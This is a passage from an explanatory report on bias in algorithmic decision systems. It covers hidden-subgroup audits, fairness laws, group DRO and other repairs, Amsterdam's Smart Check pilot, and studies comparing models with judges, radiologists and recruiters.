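The search also found a medically important group in a set of skin-lesion images. In 60% of runs, it split the harmless lesions photographed without a coloured patch into two clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose 77% of the lesions in one cluster and under 7% in the other. The model's AUC was 0.96 overall but 0.87 when the only harmless lesions included were those that had needed a biopsy, so it did worse on cases that doctors also found hard to diagnose. A clinic that set its threshold from the overall result could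 miss more cancers among these difficult cases than it intended.

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, presented at the MICCAI medical-imaging conference in 2025, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues adapted a later method to check models already in use. The adapted method describes each image with numbers from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, adds the tested model's predictions, and sorts the images into 15 clusters. It forms the clusters without diagnoses or patient records, but someone still needs the diagnoses to calculate accuracy.

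The researchers first planted two misleading marks in chest X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, and gave the search no information about either. It found clusters whose accuracy matched that of the planted groups. On X-rays without planted marks, it repeatedly found clusters with less than 60% accuracy, although most clusters had around 90%. Sorting the patients by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, had revealed no group with accuracy that low. The clusters did not correspond to age, sex or ethnicity, so a conventional fairness report would have missed them.

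The most dramatic result, from skin lesions, is harder to interpret. The search found a cluster of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate, so the model must have classified nearly all the harmless ones as malignant. The cluster may be a distinct kind of lesion that the model tends to misclassify. It may also be just a collection of lesions the model flagged as malignant, because the search uses the model's predictions and, at the setting chosen for this data, gives them a lot of weight. When malignant lesions are rare, most of the lesions a model flags are harmless, even if it has no particular blind spot. A dermatologist would have to look at the images to tell which explanation is right.

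### Who does the testing

Developers are best placed to run these tests because they have the model and the data and can change both. They can also keep the results private. UK police chiefs knew about the unequal false matches for more than a year before the public did.

Outsiders can publish what they find, but they first need access to something they can test. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a hospital's records and risk scores, and the journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare model needed the model itself. Buolamwini and Gebru needed much less, since anyone could send photographs to the commercial programs they tested. Their audit seems to have led to repairs. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that the three companies named in the first audit had since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the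 first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

Journalism has exposed faults that officials had reasons to keep quiet about, but usually after people have been harmed. Journalists also choose cases that look bad, so their findings can't show how common such faults are. Publishing their data helps others find mistakes in their analysis. ProPublica published its COMPAS data, which let Barenstein find 998 people it had wrongly included.

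Some governments now require tests. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio between the groups' selection rates.

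The city's rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from many employers, provided it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers use one vendor, each with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and each employer's model selects 500 white applicants. Nine of the models select 475 Black applicants and the tenth selects 300. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.60, far below the usual limit of 0.8, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.92. In the pymetrics hiring data, pooled figures did hide bias in individual positions.

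Few employers have published audit reports. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found reports from 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the city had found one.

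The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

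### Training for the worst-off group

Once developers know which group a model fails, they can retrain it with different priorities, most simply by reweighting. In the example of groups A and B, ordinary training gave A's average loss a weight of 0.9 and B's a weight of 0.1. Reweighting gives each a weight of 0.5, either by multiplying the losses or by using examples from B more often in training.

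Equal weights don't guarantee equal results. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on A and 0.6 on B, and another has a loss of 0.4 on both. The equally weighted averages are 0.35 and 0.40, so reweighting still prefers the model that is much worse for B. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, would choose the other one. It looks for the model that minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

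Sagawa and colleagues judge each model only by how it does on its worst group. They train the model in small steps. The computer keeps a weight for every group, and at each step it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the model using the new weights. If two groups start at 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, one small step might change their weights to 0.475 and 0.525. The group with the higher loss keeps gaining influence until its loss comes down.

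The standard test for these methods is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, so the model can usually get the answer from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues also used pairs of sentences. The model had to decide whether the two sentences agreed, and words like "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction.

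| Training method | Birds: average accuracy | Birds: worst group | Sentences: average accuracy | Sentences: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Reweighting achieved most of the possible gain on the bird task, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the sentence task. The researchers think it gave too much weight to the rare group and too little to the others. Group DRO worked on both tasks, but lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

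This method did not work on its own. With standard settings, the hair-colour model still memorised its training photographs, so no group lagged behind in training for the method to improve. On new photographs, its worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. That accuracy rose only when the researchers also prevented memorisation, either with a much stronger penalty or by stopping the training early.

A repair that takes less computation is to retrain only the network's last layer, on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. This assumes that the network has learned to recognise the bird as well as the background, but gives the background too much weight. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) explain why some of the problem remains. Just before the last layer, many image networks average each feature over the whole picture, so a single number can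 mix evidence from the bird with evidence from the water behind it. The last layer then cannot reduce the water's influence without losing some of the evidence from the bird.

They measured this on pictures that each joined a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit. The object determined the label, and the digit was misleading. They swapped one half at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The object accounted for 70% of the total effect after ordinary training and 82% after retraining the last layer. Replacing the averaging step with one that learns which parts of the picture to use raised the object's share to 95%. In a network trained on data where the digit was useless, the object's share was 96%.

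### Repairs without group labels

All of these methods need someone to label the groups, which nobody will have done if nobody has noticed the shortcut. GEORGE's second stage uses its clusters as the groups for group DRO. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, compared with 90.7% using the true labels. On hair colour it reached only 52.4%, compared with 85.9% using the true labels. When the researchers made the clusters with a different image model, the hair-colour result rose to 86.0%, but the Waterbirds result got worse. A developer without group labels would have had no sure way to know which image model to use.

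The preprint *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) uses a simpler signal, which is whether the finished model changes its prediction when a training picture is blurred. A waterbird on water fits the general rule the model has learned, so blurring rarely changes the prediction. The model has had to memorise a waterbird on land individually, so blurring changes that prediction more easily. Blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the birds on the wrong background, compared with 7% of landbirds on land and 4% of waterbirds on water.

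Kumar then retrained the model so that the fragile and stable pictures of each kind of bird counted equally. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he rebalanced using the true groups. The method achieved about four-fifths of the gain from using the true groups even though 293 of the 462 pictures it flagged were ordinary, because giving an ordinary picture extra weight does little harm.

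The result comes from a single training run on one data set, and Kumar did not compare the method with earlier ones under the same conditions. The choice of blur may also have helped, because a strong blur removes the details of a bird but leaves the background colours, so it is well suited to finding shortcuts based on backgrounds. If the shortcut were a small hospital tag, the blur could erase the tag and change the predictions that had relied on it, and the method would then flag the wrong patients. The method needs tests on such shortcuts before a hospital could trust it.

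### When the test set has two examples

Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but many real problems offer even fewer examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five repair methods under harder conditions. Most of its experiments used 1,000 images, and each group that contradicted the shortcut had eight images for training and two for validation, which means choosing between versions of a model.

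The table shows worst-group accuracy on separate, much larger test sets, except for the follicles, where data were scarce. CFKD, in the last column, alters copies of images so that the model's prediction changes, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the copy to the training data with its original label.

| Task and misleading cue | No repair | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | CFKD |
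|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; a bold watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; the person's sex | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Cancer in tissue; one hospital's colours, cue tied to both answers | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Cancer in tissue; one hospital's colours, cue tied to one answer | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

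Most of the repairs helped, but none was reliable. Group DRO and CFKD each gave the best result in two rows and made things worse in another. Retraining the last layer did best on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images instead of eight. This suggests that the number of examples matters at least as much as the choice of method.

The comparison somewhat favours CFKD, which Bender helped to develop. CFKD's "expert" was a second model trained on balanced data, which a real developer wouldn't have. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to networks that had already memorised most of their training images, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training.

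The validation images caused a more basic problem. With two examples, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A repaired model that is no better than a coin toss for that group has a one-in-four chance of getting both images right, so a developer who tries 20 independent versions of such a model will almost certainly find at least one that scores 100%. Delzer and Bender saw this happen, mainly with two methods that try to remove the shortcut's direction from the network's activations. Validation scores were consistently higher than the repaired models' scores on new images. On one version of the hair-colour task, using validation scores to choose a setting also left the researchers with a worse model than one they had already trained.

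Searching for the groups automatically was unreliable too. The researchers clustered maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, which worked well only on artificial images of squares. On the tissue images, the search picked out a black bar covering part of some pictures instead of the difference in colour between hospitals. The bar was unusual, but it was not the fault the researchers were trying to repair.

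### Corrections that stay behind

A repair that works at one hospital may not work at the next. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the study that linked a model's ability to recognise demographics with larger fairness gaps. They used images of chests, skin and eyes, including six collections of chest X-rays from around the world. They corrected models with several methods, including group DRO and training that discourages a network from representing race, sex or age.

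On new patients from the original source, the corrections narrowed the gaps in error rates while keeping overall performance high. But the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from other hospitals. Suppose, for example, that a model misses more disease in women at one hospital because that hospital usually X-rays women on an older machine. Making the model more sensitive for women would fix the problem there. At a hospital where men more often get the older machine, the same correction would help women when men need it more.

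Yang and colleagues found that the models that encoded the least demographic information tended to stay fairer in new settings. This gives developers a better way to choose a model when they can't test it everywhere, but it doesn't guarantee a fair result. In the comparison of 299 chest X-ray models, false positive rates differed by race even when the encoder had learned nothing about race. Both findings support measuring each group's errors again at the new hospital, which may have to change the threshold as well as the model.

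### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do almost everything critics of welfare algorithms had asked for. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

Caseworkers in the city decided which welfare applications to investigate more closely. Officials hoped that a model, Smart Check, would make the selection more accurate and fairer, so that fewer people would be investigated unnecessarily. The model was used only on new applications, where catching a mistake prevents a wrong payment that the person might spend before the city demands it back.

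The team chose a readable model from the same family as Caruana's pneumonia model. It used 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and whether they had applied for benefits before. The team left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The city also consulted outside experts and the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project and questioned whether the city should use such a system at all.

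The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. When the team tested it, it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it had no information about nationality. This was probably partly because officials had chosen whom to investigate in those past cases. The team reweighted the training data, and in further tests the difference largely disappeared.

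In 2023 the city ran the model on real applications for three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more applications for investigation than caseworkers did, although officials had wanted fewer, and it was little better than caseworkers at picking out applications with mistakes. The city abandoned the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on it.

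The reversal has several possible explanations. New applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, as patients differ between hospitals. The reweighting may have fitted accidental patterns in a fairly small set of cases. Chance may also have contributed, since a three-month pilot produces a limited number of wrong flags in each group. A longer trial might have distinguished between these explanations, but it would have put more people through investigations chosen by a model that had shown no clear benefit.

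Amsterdam's pilot revealed Smart Check's failure before the system went into full use. The city measured errors by group on live cases and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, in contrast, used its model for about four years. If Amsterdam had relied on the tests after the reweighting, it would have put the system into full use believing the bias was gone.

### Which causes have dependable repairs?

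A badly chosen target is among the easier faults to repair, if a better measure exists. In a development test, changing the hospital score's target cut the racial gap in illness among patients with the same score by 84%. A wrong rule, such as Robodebt's averaging, is even easier to fix because the agency can stop using it.

When a model is much less accurate for one group, a better model can close most of the gap. The strongest evidence comes from two cases in face recognition, the companies named in the 2018 audit and the replacement for the UK police software. In both cases, people could establish the right answer for every photograph and test the new version the same way as the old one.

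Reweighting or group DRO usually helps a great deal with a known shortcut if developers can label the groups and have at least dozens of examples of each. Most of the evidence for this, however, comes from benchmarks such as Waterbirds. Where possible, changing the data may be safer, for example by cropping out a hospital's marker or including both sick and healthy patients from every hospital. Shortcuts that nobody has noticed have no dependable repair yet. Subgroup search can give an expert images to review, but methods that work without an expert have succeeded on some data sets and failed on others.

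Distribution shift has no permanent repair, because a correction that works at one hospital or in one year can fail in the next. The people who run the system have to keep measuring its errors by group and adjusting it. If outcomes are recorded only for people whom earlier decisions selected, retraining on the same records won't supply the missing outcomes, so an agency or lender first needs outcomes from some randomly chosen cases. When a gap in error rates follows from different base rates between groups, retraining can only replace one kind of unfairness with another unless the predictions improve.

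## Are these systems still better than the people they replace?

Some faults cannot be reliably fixed, so a hospital or court may have to choose between a system with known uneven errors and the people who would otherwise decide. Those people also make uneven errors, which vary from person to person and are harder to measure. Kline and colleagues had to send about 83,000 fictitious job applications to measure discrimination by large companies, while a researcher can give a model the same résumé under two names as often as necessary. People can also be hard to correct. According to *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), training judges to reduce implicit bias generally works for only a few hours to days.

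These are good reasons to consider using a flawed system, but only a direct comparison can show whether it decides better than people do.

### Bail decisions in New York City

After an arrest, a US judge may have to decide whether to jail a defendant until trial. The decision depends heavily on what the defendant would do if released, something an algorithm can be trained to predict. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained one on New York City cases and simulated letting it choose whom to jail. In the simulation, it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider, but violent and other crimes also fell.

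The researchers had no outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail. They partly addressed this with contraction, which tests an algorithm against strict judges using only defendants whom lenient judges released. It works here because courts assign cases to judges almost at random. But to simulate decisions for the whole city, the researchers also had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on released defendants with similar records.

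That estimate could be too favourable to the algorithm, because a judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that the records don't show. Suppose the algorithm jails 100 people whom judges released, 40 of whom failed to return to court, and releases 100 whom judges jailed. If similar defendants who were released failed to return 10% of the time, the swap seems to prevent 30 failures. But if the judges had noticed real warning signs and 25 of the 100 they jailed would have failed to return, it prevents only 15. The algorithm loses its advantage only if 40 or more of them would have failed to return.

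Kleinberg and colleagues found that the city could make these gains while reducing racial disparities, though it wouldn't get both automatically. Another group of economists estimated that a sophisticated algorithm for New York bail decisions discriminated against Black defendants even though it did not use race as an input.

Judges might also have goals that the algorithm ignores. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant has small children at home may have judged the risk correctly. The economist Ashesh Rambachan used the same New York data to look for decisions that such preferences could not explain. According to Courthouse News, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so some of the other judges may have made such mistakes too.

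Judges usually see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Letting every judge overrule the algorithm would therefore lose much of its benefit, but forbidding overrides would waste the judgement of the other 10%. A court would do better to find out which judges improve on the algorithm.

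### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, often with a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Their extra pain comes either from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

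Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported, rather than what grade a radiologist would give. They trained and tuned it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on X-rays from 1,295 other people.

| Patients compared | Racial gap in pain score | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
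| Patients with the same standard grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same network score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also predicted pain better than the standard grade did within each racial group, so it had not simply learned to recognise race and predict pain from that.

The choice of target made this possible, because a network trained to copy the standard grades would have learned to repeat their omissions. The training data mattered too. Networks trained on diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large set with no Black patients.

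Severe arthritis on an X-ray makes surgery more likely. If doctors defined "severe" by the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. The study didn't test whether surgery would help these patients, and the researchers could not say which features the network used. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. But the study shows that a human standard can be unfair to a group for decades, and that a model can help reveal the unfairness.

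### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI in a working breast screening service. From April 2021 to December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI support. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them. This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

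The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
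| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, and ecancer reported that AI support reduces the rate by that much. The trial can't establish this, because its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did.

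The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. The AI group therefore had about 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the two groups similar. Screening with AI probably found some of these extra cancers years before they would have caused symptoms, which could save lives. Others might never have caused any harm, and treating those women would harm them needlessly. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish the two kinds.

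Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, but sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The planned breakdowns covered age, density and type of cancer, but not ethnicity, so a country with a different population would have to check whether the gain holds across its own ethnic groups.

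### People and language models

Comparisons with language models are newer, and most use invented cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a fictional war-crimes case that other researchers had already tested on US federal judges and law students. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, whereas GPT-4o and the students followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Whether the model is preferable depends on whether one thinks judges should apply the law strictly or that mercy is part of their job.

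*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* found that, in other legal cases, language models showed a weaker halo effect than people, meaning that one good impression influenced their other judgements less, but a stronger tendency to judge victims as virtuous. Results also differed between models and between runs of the same model, so a court could not assume that a new model would have the biases measured in an old one.

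*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models using the design that Kline and colleagues had used on human employers. It gave the models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names were typically Black or white.

| Who decided | Advantage for white names, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human employers (Kline and colleagues) | +1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 |
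| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14, not significant |

Every model released since 2024 either favoured Black names or showed no significant gap, and most also favoured women. The evidence that the bias reversed depends on a single older model, but the newer models clearly don't favour white names as the human employers did. Some favour Black names by about as much, which is also discrimination.

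The average gap can hide how much a name matters to individuals. With Llama 3.1 8B, changing the name reversed the decision in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these reversals cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3 points. The prompts were short, and Karvonen and Marks found that more realistic ones can produce much larger gaps.

AI may also help when humans still make the decision. Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 real job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. In a survey, they also reported gender discrimination half as often as those interviewed by humans, according to Chicago Booth. However, *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, in Poets&Quants for Execs, notes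 that there was no evidence that the recruiters actually discriminated. The survey is therefore better evidence of how applicants felt than of how recruiters treated them.

### Who loses when the average improves

A system that makes far fewer mistakes than people can still leave one group worse off. Suppose human officials are wrong about 12% of the people in both group A (900,000 people) and group B (100,000). Replacing them with Model 1 from the start of this report, which was wrong about 3% of A and 23% of B, would reduce total errors from 120,000 to 50,000, but errors on group B would rise from 12,000 to 23,000. Model 2, which was wrong about 5% of A and 7% of B, would help both groups and make only 2,000 more errors than Model 1. An agency that compared Model 1 only with its officials might never look for Model 2.

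Credit is an example of uneven gains. Gao and colleagues cite Fuster and others (2022), who found that machine learning can predict loan defaults more accurately and still widen the gaps between racial groups.

Replacing many people with one system also removes second chances, since a person whom one employer misjudges may impress the next. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely between employers. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested what might happen if language models took over hiring. They asked ten open models to choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, changing names and graduation dates to suggest different races, sexes and ages. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants.

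Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. It also raised the share of applicants whom every model rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of that increase may be harmless, since good judges should agree about weak applicants. But the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, and qualifications can't explain the differences because the same profiles appeared in every group. Bone and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to age, because post-training made the models less likely to choose older applicants.

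People can also give reasons, which helps someone challenge a decision. A defendant who learns that a judge jailed him for missing two court dates can show that the record belongs to someone else. But stated reasons can be wrong. A judge swayed by sympathy may sincerely cite only the law, and this influence showed up in the war-crimes experiment only because different judges saw different versions of the defendant. An agency that uses a model can preserve people's ability to challenge decisions, in part, by telling them which facts the model used and letting them correct mistakes.

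These studies also measure only part of what makes a decision good. The bail simulation counts missed court dates and crimes, but not the job a defendant loses while in jail or the effect on the defendant's children. Studies of hiring often stop at the interview or the offer, before anyone knows how well the applicant would do the job. Comparing an algorithm with people only on the outcome in the data favours the algorithm, because it was trained to predict that outcome.

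### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives people and the system the same cases, or randomly assigns similar cases to each, and counts errors separately for each affected group. It also measures how people perform with the system's help, since most organisations use it that way. Their performance can differ greatly from the system's alone, as it did when a biased model misled clinicians. The comparison should include the existing process, the proposed system and at least one alternative system.

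MASAI comes closest to answering this question because it randomly assigned women, tested radiologists and AI together, and reported results by age and breast density. The bail study compared decisions on the same defendants and considered race, but it simulated the algorithm's decisions instead of testing them in court. The language-model studies can test far more combinations of race, sex and age than a medical trial can, but they mostly use invented people, whose later performance nobody can observe.

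The effect of wide adoption is the hardest to measure, because a trial in one hospital or company can't show what happens when all of them use the same system. Bone and colleagues simulated this for hiring, but their simulation didn't include human employers choosing between the same applicants. Researchers could compare the two by giving the same applications to recruiters at many companies and to several models, then counting how many people in each group were rejected by every recruiter and how many by every model.
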